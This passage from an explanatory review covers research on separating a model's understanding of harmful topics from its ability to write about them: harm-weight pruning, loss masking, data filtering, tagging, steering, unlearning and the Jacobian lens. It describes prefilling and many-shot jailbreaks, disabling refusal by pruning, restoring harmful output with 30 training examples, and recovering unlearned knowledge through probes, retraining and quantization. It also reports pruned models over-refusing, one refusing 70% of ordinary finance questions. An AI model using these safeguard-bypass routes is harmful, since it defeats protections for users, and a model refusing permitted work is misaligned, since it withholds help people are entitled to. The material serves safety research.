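Setting a weight to zero changes it by minus its own value, so the loss changes by roughly minus the score. If the score is negative, removing the weight raises the loss and makes the harmful reply less likely, so the weight was helping to produce that reply. A weight with a positive score was making the reply less likely, and the researchers keep it.

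They also score every weight on ordinary instructions and replies, this time ignoring the sign, because a weight with a large effect in either direction is worth protecting. Finally, they take the weights with the most negative harmful scores, drop any that rank high on the ordinary replies, and set the rest to zero. Here is how that works for three invented weights:

| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful reply | Harmful score | Ordinary score, sign ignored | Result |
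|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.01 | Set to zero |
| B | −2 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.9 | Kept, because ordinary replies need it |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | Kept, because it works against the harmful reply |

Removing A raises the loss by about 0.4, which multiplies the probability of the harmful reply by e^−0.4, or about 0.67. This estimate assumes that each weight acts independently and that the loss changes linearly. Neither assumption holds in a real model, so the researchers still had to test the pruned models.

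### What pruning removed

They removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, 0.001% is 80,000.

A pruned model might write less harmful text simply because it refuses more, so the researchers tested the models with jailbreaks, techniques for getting round safety training. In one of these, prefilling, the tester writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. A classifier scored the answers from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for detailed help. With prefilling, pruning cut Llama's score from 0.55 to 0.04 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen's from 0.17 to zero. Each model's accuracy on trivia questions fell by only about four percentage points.

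Other jailbreaks gave similar results, except for many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which a chatbot complies with harmful requests. With 256 exchanges, the pruned Llama scored 0.24, compared with 0.43 before pruning. With 16 exchanges, pruning made no real difference. Both Qwen models resisted this attack after pruning.

The effect also carried over between kinds of harm. The researchers chose weights using only malware requests, leaving out any requests that overlapped with the category they would test. Removing those weights also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Removing an equal number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Removing the next-ranked weights reduced harmful output, but by less.

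### Generating, refusing, explaining and detecting

In the comparison most directly relevant to comprehension, the researchers then tested whether each pruned model could still refuse a harmful request, explain why it was harmful, and identify it as harmful when asked a yes-or-no question. The yes-or-no test also included harmless versions of the requests.

The pruned models refused most of these tasks, even when the researchers asked only for an explanation. To get past the refusals, they prefilled the start of the answer. For detection they used a neutral phrase, and for explanation they used the first ten tokens of a suitable explanation. Asterisks mark the results with prefilling.

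| | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers, 0 to 1* | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations, 1 to 5* | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests called harmful (%)* | 99 | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| Harmless requests called harmful (%)* | 2 | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| Refused to answer harmful requests (%) | 85 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
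| Refused to explain the harm (%) | 50 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Refused to classify requests (%) | 2 | 18 | 0 | 91 |

Both models kept most of their comprehension and could still explain what was wrong with requests that they could no longer usefully answer. But Llama now called about a third of harmless requests harmful, and the models rarely showed their understanding without help. Orgad and colleagues suggest that content moderation needs models of this kind, but a moderator could hardly use a model that refuses to classify 91% of what it reads.

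Another possible explanation for the surviving comprehension is that the ability to write long answers is more easily damaged than the ability to say yes or no. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues) found that ordinary pruning often spares multiple-choice tasks and breaks text generation. That could account for the detection results, but not for the explanations, which are also free text, or the answers to trivia questions, which stayed as coherent as before.

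### Is it a double dissociation?

Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation between generating harmful content and refusing, meaning that a model can lose either ability and keep the other. Removing the generation weights left refusal intact, as the table shows. Removing weights that support refusal cut refusals from 85% to 6% in Llama and from 100% to 4% in Qwen, and both models then wrote harmful answers without prefilling.

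These two results are weaker evidence than a double dissociation usually provides, because refusing and complying are alternative responses to the same request. Suppose a model had a single switch between them, with some weights pushing towards compliance and others towards refusal. Removing either group of weights would make the opposite response more likely, which would produce the same pattern of results.

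Removing both groups of weights is a more informative test. If the generation weights only controlled whether the model refuses, removing them should have little effect once it can't refuse. With refusal disabled and the answer prefilled, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 on requests that the researchers had not used to choose the weights. The pruned 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.13 and the 32-billion one 0.46. Pruning therefore damages the writing of harmful answers, often so badly that the model repeats a single letter or loops over a garbled warning, but two of the three models kept much of the ability. These results are also less impressive than the 82% to 95% reductions the study reports for the same attack on its validation requests, where the researchers picked the best setting for each model.

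The location of the weights is further evidence against a single switch. The researchers could disable refusal by removing refusal weights from only five to seven consecutive layers. Disabling generation took half the layers in Llama, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough.

The evidence that a model can lose the ability to write harmful content and still recognise it is stronger than the evidence for the reverse. The researchers looked for weights whose removal would stop a model from detecting harm but leave its other abilities intact. They found none in Llama, where detection, trivia accuracy and coherence all collapsed together. They found some in Qwen, but the pruned model answered "no" about every request, harmful or harmless, and still explained the harms well, scoring 4.5 out of 5. It seems to have lost the ability to answer "yes" more than the ability to recognise harm.

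Refusal and understanding are harder to separate. After the researchers removed the refusal weights, Llama classified 39% of harmless requests as harmful, and Qwen failed to recognise 37% of harmful ones. A method that removed about 2,600 times as many weights left Qwen recognising only 18% of harmful requests. When asked why a request to pirate software was harmful, it replied that the phrase was ambiguous and might refer to games about pirates. This fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that removing the refusal direction from Llama damages its moral judgement.

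### Thirty examples bring much of it back

Orgad and colleagues then trained the pruned models on 30 harmful requests with compliant answers, which largely restored their harmful output. A model can't learn about malware, fraud and poisons from 30 examples, so the pruned models must have kept most of that knowledge.

The recovery was incomplete. When another model judged how useful the answers would be to a criminal, the unpruned models had a median score of 9 out of 10 after the same training, while the pruned models produced many more answers scoring 1 to 4. Some of the pruned models' answers had the format of a harmful answer without the substance. When asked to develop a tool for generating fake reviews, the pruned Llama gave the tool a name and a one-sentence description, while the unpruned version listed the tool's features. When asked for a poem praising a genocide, the pruned model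 wrote one condemning it.

Still, anyone who can download a pruned model can retrain it this way, so pruning alone offers little protection for open-weight models. Orgad and colleagues present pruning as a way to study models rather than as a defence ready for use.

They describe the weights as necessary for harmful generation but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only these weights can't write anything. Even "necessary" needs some qualification, given how much harmful output survived in Llama and the larger Qwen.

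### Other attempts to find the weights

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, reached a similar result with a cruder method. They scored each weight by its size and by how active its input was when the model wrote unsafe replies, compared with safe ones. Removing about 3% of the weights in Mistral-7B cut unsafe replies from 22.8% to 1.2%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 22.7% to 46.0%.

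Si and colleagues also argue that the pruned model still recognises unsafe requests, because it predicts the words of those requests about as well as before. This is weak evidence, since a model can predict the next word of a request without recognising that the request is harmful. They also didn't test the model with its refusals disabled. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusals in a later version of Mistral-7B and found that pruning reduced its harmfulness by only 12% when they limited the loss in trivia accuracy to five points. Much of the improvement that Si and colleagues found may therefore come from the model refusing more often.

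Other work suggests there may be no single set of weights to find. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, edited weights to stop models from obeying instructions to lie. They compared two rules for choosing the weights, and the sets chosen overlapped by at most 4%. Both sets worked, raising honest answers in Llama-3.1-8B from 31% to 76% with one and to 88% with the other. Similarly, Orgad and colleagues' two methods for removing refusal chose sets with almost nothing in common.

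A successful pruning therefore shows that a behaviour depends on the removed weights, but other weights may matter just as much. An earlier version of Orgad and colleagues' paper was titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. The new title drops "unified" and describes the mechanism as shared across harm types, which is closer to what the experiments support.

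In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked instead for safety-specific directions in weight space, along which many weights change together, and found none. They trained models on a mixture of maths problems and harmful examples, then removed the supposed safety directions from the resulting weight changes. This reduced both harmfulness and maths ability.

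This doesn't directly contradict the pruning results, because a few scattered weights need not form one of the main directions in which training moves a model. Model size may also matter. Ponkshe and colleagues tested models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful generation from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, and at 7 billion they could do so only with significant side effects.

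### Where the separation comes from

Orgad and colleagues argue that safety training creates the separation. They measured how far pruning could reduce harmfulness before trivia accuracy dropped by more than five points. With prefilling, the reduction was 47.5% in the pretrained-only version of Llama and 92.2% in the chat version.

OLMo 3 allows a finer comparison because its developers published checkpoints from successive stages of training. The table shows the same measure for the 7-billion-parameter model, as a percentage reduction in harmfulness. The researchers disabled refusal only in the last three checkpoints.

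| Checkpoint | Prefilling | Prefilling, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1 | – |
| Further pretraining | 46.4 | – |
| Training on long texts | 70.4 | – |
| Imitating sample replies | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| Learning from preferred and rejected replies | 98.0 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 72.8 |

After OLMo had learned to imitate sample replies, pruning reduced its harmful output mostly by making it refuse more, and the reduction shrank when it couldn't refuse. After it had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, most of the reduction remained even when it couldn't refuse. Orgad and colleagues infer that training first teaches the model a habit of refusing and later concentrates harmful generation in fewer weights.

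The comparison is suggestive, but each checkpoint has also had more training of every kind than the one before, and nobody has run a controlled experiment to isolate the effect of safety training. The Qwen results also fit the theory poorly. Pruning reduced harmfulness by 93.5% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had only been pretrained. Orgad and colleagues point out that this model used the language of refusal or caution in 48% of its replies before pruning, so it had probably seen examples of refusal in pretraining. But OLMo, after further pretraining, used such language in 45% of its replies, and pruning reduced its harmfulness by only 46.4%. OLMo is half the size, which may be part of the reason.

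The idea that safety training reorganises a model seems to conflict with an influential earlier result. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a small model that often completed prompts with obscenities. Certain inputs cause its feed-forward blocks to add stored vectors to the activations, and some of these vectors make obscene words more likely. The researchers trained the model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected text. The model's toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.21.

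But the toxic vectors had barely changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. Small changes throughout the model had shifted the activations so that they triggered the toxic vectors less. The researchers could make the model toxic again by reactivating those vectors, and they concluded that training had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

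Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, corrected part of this account. In GPT-2 medium and three larger models, they reduced the activity of the most toxic neurons to its level after DPO training and changed nothing else. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the training's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, about half of which pushed towards toxicity and half away from it.

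The 2024 and 2026 findings conflict less than they seem to. In both, the harmful ability remains after safety training, and a jailbreak or a little retraining can bring it out. A weight can also become critical without changing, because the pruning score multiplies the weight by a gradient that depends on every other weight in the model. Thousands of tiny changes to other weights could therefore make a harmful reply rely on fewer weights than before. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and rude completions from GPT-2 are a different behaviour from compliance with a harmful request.

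### Would it work for any topic?

The results so far concern harm, and a model might not store other subjects in the same way. Orgad and colleagues tested this by applying the method to factual knowledge. They used each model's answers to 1,000 trivia questions to choose weights, then removed increasing numbers of them. The ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy, so the method could not remove factual recall without damaging an unrelated ability.

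This control shows that pruning doesn't neatly isolate every target a researcher chooses, which makes the result for harm more convincing. It also suggests that pruning may not work well for removing an arbitrary topic. The researchers did not check whether a model that could no longer state a fact could still recognise it.

The weights found for harm don't seem to be specific to one topic. Pruning weights chosen for malware also affected hate speech, and the damage spread to harmless questions on subjects where safety training has also taught the models to refuse some requests. Llama refused 2% of ordinary questions about personal finance before pruning and 70% afterwards. The Qwen models nearly always answered, but after pruning the smaller one began 73% of its replies with an apology and the larger one 46%.

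Pruning is therefore an unpromising way to enforce the ban on Toyota in AutoVia's assistant. A general-purpose model would not have been trained to refuse questions about Toyota. If Orgad and colleagues are right that the separation comes from refusal training, such a model probably has no distinct set of weights for answering those questions, and removing the weights it does use could also remove much of its other knowledge about cars.

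## Can a model learn about a topic from text it is not trained to write?

Pruning removes an ability after training has created it. A developer can also act earlier, by changing how the model trains on risky text. Suppose a developer has collected millions of forum posts, some of them abusive. The simplest option is to leave out the abusive posts. The developer could also tag them as harmful, or train the model on them as usual and suppress abusive replies afterwards. A fourth option is to include the abusive posts as context without training the model to predict them.

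Leaving text out of the pretraining data can reduce a model's comprehension as well as its engagement. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text made a model less likely to write such text, but also worse at identifying it. Wang and colleagues designed SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate) so that a model could learn to identify toxic text without becoming more likely to write it.

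### Reading without predicting

A classifier first labels every token in the training text as safe or risky. For a safe token, the model gets the ordinary penalty, −log p, where p is the probability it gave that token. For a risky token, SLUNG substitutes a penalty that doesn't reward the model for predicting it. In Masked SLUNG, the substitute is zero. In Unlikelihood SLUNG, it is −log(1 − p), which rises as the risky token becomes more probable. Suppose the model gives a risky token a probability of 0.2:

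| Training | Penalty | Direct effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −log 0.2 = 1.61 | Pushes it up |
| Masked SLUNG | 0 | None |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | −log 0.8 = 0.22 | Pushes it down |

Ordinary and unlikelihood training also differ in how strongly they push on a token's score, which the model computes before turning scores into probabilities. The gradient measures this push. Ordinary training pushes the score up with a strength of 1 − p, or 0.8 here, while unlikelihood training pushes it down with a strength of p, or 0.2. Unlikelihood training therefore has little effect on tokens the model would hardly ever write and a strong effect on those it probably would.

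Both variants leave the risky tokens visible to the model. In the earlier example, where "That was uncalled for" follows an insult, Masked SLUNG trains the model to predict the reply but not the insult. The model still computes activations for the insult and can use them to predict later tokens. Training improves its prediction of the reply by adjusting the weights, including those that produce the insult's activations. The model therefore learns to represent the insult in ways that help it predict the safe text that follows.

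This works only if the safe text depends on the risky text. If the post ends with the insult, or the next sentence is about the weather, training teaches the model little about the insult.

### Toxic posts

Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B, a small open model whose developers had filtered toxic text out of its pretraining data. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining, but replaced about 212 million of them with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. A classifier that scored each sentence rated 97 million of these tokens as not toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and only 34 million as definitely toxic. Masked SLUNG treated both the possibly toxic and the definitely toxic tokens as risky. Unlikelihood SLUNG penalised only the definitely toxic tokens, because penalising the possibly toxic ones slightly damaged the model.

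The researchers compared the results with those of the original OLMo, of a version trained in the ordinary way on all the Reddit text, and of a version trained only on the non-toxic sentences in that text. To measure engagement, they had each model continue 2,000 prompts and used an automatic rater to score the toxicity of the continuations. To measure comprehension, they trained linear probes on the models' last layer to distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones.

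The original OLMo wrote the least toxic text but had the worst probe score. Ordinary training on all the Reddit text improved the probe score, but the resulting model wrote the most toxic text. Both SLUNG models had better probe scores than this model and wrote less toxic text. Training on the non-toxic sentences alone did not improve the probe score, so the improvement came from reading toxic text, not from exposure to Reddit text in general. SLUNG kept its advantage after the researchers trained all the models to follow instructions.

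The separation was incomplete. In shorter runs with 20 to 320 million tokens of toxic Reddit documents, adding more of these documents made the Masked SLUNG model's own writing more toxic, although far less than ordinary training did. The classifier may have missed some toxic sentences, or the model may have picked up a hostile tone from sentences that were harmless on their own.

Unlikelihood SLUNG's penalty on toxic posts seems to have had a different side effect, making the model worse at predicting Reddit posts in general. The model's perplexity on new, harmless Reddit text was 17.9, compared with 17.1 for Masked SLUNG. (Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.)

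The experiment shows that SLUNG made toxicity easier for a probe to read from the models' activations, which is a useful first step towards a model that can moderate content. It doesn't show that the models understand toxicity, because a probe can read information that a model never uses, and the researchers didn't ask the models to classify a comment or explain what was wrong with it.

### Facts about an author without the name

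The second experiment tested comprehension by asking the models questions. Wang and colleagues used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, so OLMo could not already have known the facts. They trained the model on the answers alone, labelled the authors' names as risky, and then asked it the questions. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was correct. All figures are percentages.

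| Training | Replies that name an author | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 3.5 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary | 34.3 | 28.2 | 51.4 |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1 | 20.8 | 44.0 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5 | 22.3 | 43.6 |

The SLUNG models learned many of the facts but rarely wrote the names. When asked what Roshni Rahman was best known for, both began their replies with "She is best known for". The masked model avoided the name even though its training did not penalise writing it. SLUNG reduced the number of fully correct answers by between a fifth and a quarter.

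Avoiding a name is much easier than avoiding a topic, because a pronoun can replace a name. The SLUNG models still answered questions about the authors without naming them, so they still engaged with the topic. If AutoVia trained its assistant this way, the assistant might compare the Corolla with the Cosmos at length while calling the Corolla "it".

The untrained model named authors most often because it copied their names from the questions. The test therefore largely measures whether a model repeats a name the user has just supplied. A harder test would describe an author's life and books and ask who the author was. That would also be closer to the copyright problem that motivated the experiment, in which a model might produce protected text the user hasn't supplied.

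Wang and colleagues left it to future work to test SLUNG throughout pretraining and to check whether the results would survive jailbreaks. They also didn't test whether a little more training would bring back the toxic text or the names.

### Masking a whole subject

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used the masking rule throughout pretraining, but with the opposite aim. They wanted models that knew as little medicine as possible but still knew related subjects such as biology. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared three methods. The first masked the loss on medical tokens, as Masked SLUNG does. The second also replaced those tokens with a blank marker, so the model never read them. The third removed whole medical documents.

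On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Their written answers were often nonsense, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. They did about as well as an unfiltered model in subjects far from medicine, though the two token-level methods made them slightly worse at biology.

This seems to contradict SLUNG, since the model with the masked loss had read the medical text and learned very little medicine from it. The results probably differ because the studies masked different parts of the text. In the author experiment, Wang and colleagues masked the names and left the facts, while Rathi and Radford masked whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", which contained the facts. A model that reads a passage without predicting it learns what it needs to predict the rest of the document, and may learn little else. That might be enough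 to recognise instructions for a nerve agent, but probably not to explain the chemistry.

Linear probes could still distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The probes did much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models were mostly separating familiar from unfamiliar text.

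Even this crude distinction can be enough for a model to learn when to refuse. The researchers trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new health questions, the model that had never read medical tokens refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and the masked model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Neither the model that had never read medical tokens nor the masked model refused many ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents learned the distinction poorly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

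Rathi and Radford don't expect this to work for toxicity. A model trained on clean text has already seen most of the words in a toxic post, so it can't rely on unfamiliar words to identify one. This may be why filtering out toxic text makes models worse at identifying it. Similarly, in the Toyota example, a model that had never read about the company might treat its name as unfamiliar, but it couldn't work out which company was "the Japanese firm behind the Prius".

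The study also includes the retraining test that the work on SLUNG lacked. The researchers trained each model on medical text until it predicted that text as well as the unfiltered model did. They also tested a model that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something. At the largest size, the masked model needed three times as much medical text as the unlearned model, and the model that had never read medical tokens needed 13 times as much. Masking therefore offered some protection, but the masked model needed less than a quarter as much text as the model that had never read medical tokens, so it had probably learned something useful from reading them.

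All of these methods depend on accurate labels. The token classifier disagreed with the reference labels about 11% of the time, and adding even a few random errors made the filtering noticeably less effective. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a method that tolerates such errors better. It trains the model to store the unwanted knowledge in a designated set of weights, which the developer can then remove.

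### Leaving the text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough test of removing whole documents from training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biology that someone might misuse to make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8 to 9% of all documents. A less strict version sent some of these documents to a classifier, which could restore them.

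The standard test for the missing knowledge is multiple-choice with four options, and the researchers found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together and had to give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The filtering caused no apparent loss of knowledge in other subjects.

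The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times as much as models protected by post-training methods could withstand. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on an unwanted subject.

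But the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read a passage and answer questions about it. If a model has a search tool, the protection from filtering may therefore depend largely on what the tool can find.

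Circuit breaking complemented the other protection because it stopped the models from answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. A model with both protections lacked the facts and also failed to use them when the abstract supplied them. But no combination of protections withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

The ability to use supplied text could also be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive material in a separate database and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users. The company could then control when the model has the material in each conversation, as long as other users couldn't supply it themselves.

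Supplying information can also change how ordinary, unfiltered models behave. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tested models that answer using retrieved documents. Every model gave harmful answers most often when one of the documents contained the answer, even if the source was as ordinary as Wikipedia. The models were safer with irrelevant documents than with documents on the topic, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the increase.

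Commercial filtering can be less specific than this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed sexual content and personal information from the pretraining data and used post-training for the rest of the safety work. They left filters for individual harms to future models.

### Tagging the text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that filtering pretraining text for safety can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them the usual safety training, and then trained them further on maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals. Afterwards, the model pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model pretrained on unfiltered text.

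This is compatible with the results of *Deep Ignorance* because the two studies measured different things. Maini and colleagues counted how often a model complied with requests, and O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it knew the answers. A filtered model may be willing to help but not know enough to do so. Filtering reduced comprehension in *Deep Ignorance*, and engagement rose slightly in the safety-pretraining experiment.

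Maini and colleagues got better results by putting the harmful material back in another form. Adding versions that another model had rewritten to explain the dangers reduced compliance to 33.6%. Adding sample refusals reduced it to 25.1%, and adding essays on why the requests were wrong, to 20.0%.

They also tagged the harmful text that remained by inserting a special token at random positions in each harmful passage, with the insertions amounting to 5% of the passage's length. They never used the token in safe text, so the model learned to assign it a higher probability near harmful content, and that probability can be used to detect harm. When the model writes, a search procedure considers several possible continuations at each step, discards the half after which the token is most likely to come next, and chooses the most plausible of the rest.

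Compliance was about 8% with tags in pretraining, and about 30% when the researchers pretrained a model normally and introduced the tags only in later training. They conclude that the association has to form early, but the comparison may exaggerate the importance of timing. The 8% model also seems to have been trained on the rewritten text, refusals and essays, which had already reduced compliance to 20% without any tags. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied the timing more directly and found a benefit from introducing such data at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

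Tagging still trains the model to write the harmful text. Wang and colleagues object to such methods because anyone with the weights can ignore the tags and run the model without the special search.

A tag can also mark the only setting in which a model is supposed to behave badly. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a "quarantine" token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems behave badly only where this token appears. They then trained it to give dangerous financial, medical and sporting advice, always with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, the model gave bad advice in 21% of its answers to new questions, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but had not been trained on the documents. When the bad advice was in German, the model also learned to answer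 in German and kept doing so without the token, so it had not ignored the training.

However, prompts that resembled the training prompts brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. The method also didn't work reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family. A simpler method, which explicitly tells the model to give harmful advice during training and drops the instruction afterwards, reduced the bad advice further.

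### Training on the text and suppressing it later

A model that has read a lot of toxic text might be easier to control, because it represents toxicity more clearly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained versions of OLMo 1B on the same clean text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table shows the toxicity of the models' responses to one set of prompts, on a scale of 0 to 100.

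| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before any treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained on clean text, but it was less toxic after every treatment in the table. This advantage shrank when more than about 10% of the training text came from 4chan.

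The proposed explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than its activations have dimensions, so some concepts must share directions in activation space. In a tiny artificial model, Li and colleagues found that a pattern rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and that the overlap fell as they added more examples of it. If the training data contains little toxic text, steering a model away from toxicity may therefore disturb unrelated concepts. Adding more should make toxicity easier to remove without affecting other concepts.

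The most extreme figure in the table is misleading because strong steering nearly doubled the 4chan model's perplexity on ordinary text. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the clean model under strong steering. The two had about the same loss on ordinary text, but the 4chan model's toxicity score was 8.2 and the clean model's was 19.8. Probe results support the proposed explanation only modestly. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher in a model with 25% of its training text from 4chan than in the clean model, although more of that model's components were very good at detecting toxicity.

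Suppressing toxic output later also leaves the ability to write it in the weights. Without steering, an automated jailbreak got harmful answers to at least 80% of requests from both the clean model and the one that had read 4chan. With strong steering, the rates were 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the other, a gap that could be due to chance with 200 requests. Later suppression therefore suits a company that runs the model on its own computers better than one that releases the weights.

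### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

A developer who has already trained on the risky text could try unlearning, but most current evidence suggests that this hides much of the knowledge without removing it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested several standard unlearning methods on fictional authors, news articles and hazardous biology. At each layer, they trained a new output step to turn the model's activations into answers, using 80% of the questions about the supposedly forgotten material, and tested it on the other 20%.

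When asked in which year a television presenter had hosted a particular party, one model answered 2004 after unlearning, but the new output step gave the correct year, 2005, from an activation three layers earlier. Across all three subjects, the researchers recovered substantial information that the models no longer gave in their answers. Earlier tests had missed some of it because they used linear probes on multiple-choice questions. One unlearning method did well on those tests but left much of the information recoverable when the new output step could write freely.

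Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a model can stop expressing information without losing any of it. If the output step does not depend on a direction in the activations, any amount of information can lie along that direction without affecting the reply. In the earlier two-number example, the refusal score likewise did not depend on the Toyota direction.

They also retrained the unlearned models on a small part of the news articles and measured how closely the models could reproduce the original text. The original model scored 56.3 before unlearning. A common unlearning method reduced this to 0.3, and retraining raised it to 41.5. Some of this recovery may be new learning rather than knowledge that unlearning had hidden. Models unlearned with two other methods scored 73.2 and 78.9 after retraining, well above the original model, so retraining must have taught them some of the text.

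A developer can try to remove the hidden information through training. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained the model against output steps designed to recover the forgotten material. This reduced the score after retraining to 26.8, so it helped but did not erase the articles.

Other studies recover the knowledge without retraining the model on it. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that a model may fail to answer a question but answer an equivalent one, much as refusals can depend on wording. Compression can also restore knowledge. To save memory, companies often store each weight with only four bits, which rounds away small changes, including those made by unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites earlier work in which this restored up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge. In its own tests, the methods whose effects survived compression had mostly changed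 the model very little, lowering accuracy on the unwanted subject by an average of only 1.6 percentage points.

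## Can a model hold a topic in mind without writing about it?

The model may not have been able to use the facts that Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered after unlearning. To understand a topic without discussing it, a model needs to represent the topic in a form it can reason with while writing about something else. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method for finding such representations, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

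### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens builds on an older technique called the logit lens. Researchers take an activation from a middle layer and pass it straight to the model's output step, skipping the remaining layers. This works fairly well in late layers but often produces gibberish in earlier ones, because the skipped layers change how activations encode information.

The Jacobian lens replaces those layers with an average of their effects. If researchers slightly increase one number in an activation, the final activation at that position changes slightly, and so do the final activations at later positions. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues computed it for a thousand passages of text and took the average:

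J = average of ∂(final activation at position t′) / ∂(activation at position t), over all passages and all t′ ≥ t

Each layer has its own J. To read a new activation h from that layer, they compute a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here norm rescales the vector, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are the lens's reading.

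Averaging across passages separates an activation's general effect on what the model is likely to say from its effect in a single passage. Suppose a nudge in one direction raises the score for "orange" by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 in three passages. The average is 0.8, so the lens associates that direction with "orange". A nudge in another direction raises the score by 3 in one passage and lowers it by 1.5 in each of the other two. The average is zero, so the lens does not associate that direction with "orange".

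Each token therefore has its own direction at each layer. The part of an activation that researchers can rebuild from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, is its sayable part. (Gurnee and colleagues call it the J-space component.)

Because t′ can be later than t, the lens can find concepts that the model could put into words if the occasion arose, even when it is about to say something else. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 is about to say "8", but in the middle layers the lens finds "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activation's "spider" component with an "ant" component, the model answered "6". Across 50 prompts of this kind, replacing the unspoken concept with another produced the matching answer 70% of the time, so the model was evidently using the unspoken concept.

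In another test, researchers added the direction for "lightning" to a model's activations while it read a message warning that somebody might have planted a thought. The model named lightning only when its reply reached the point of identifying the thought.

### Citrus fruit and a crooked painting

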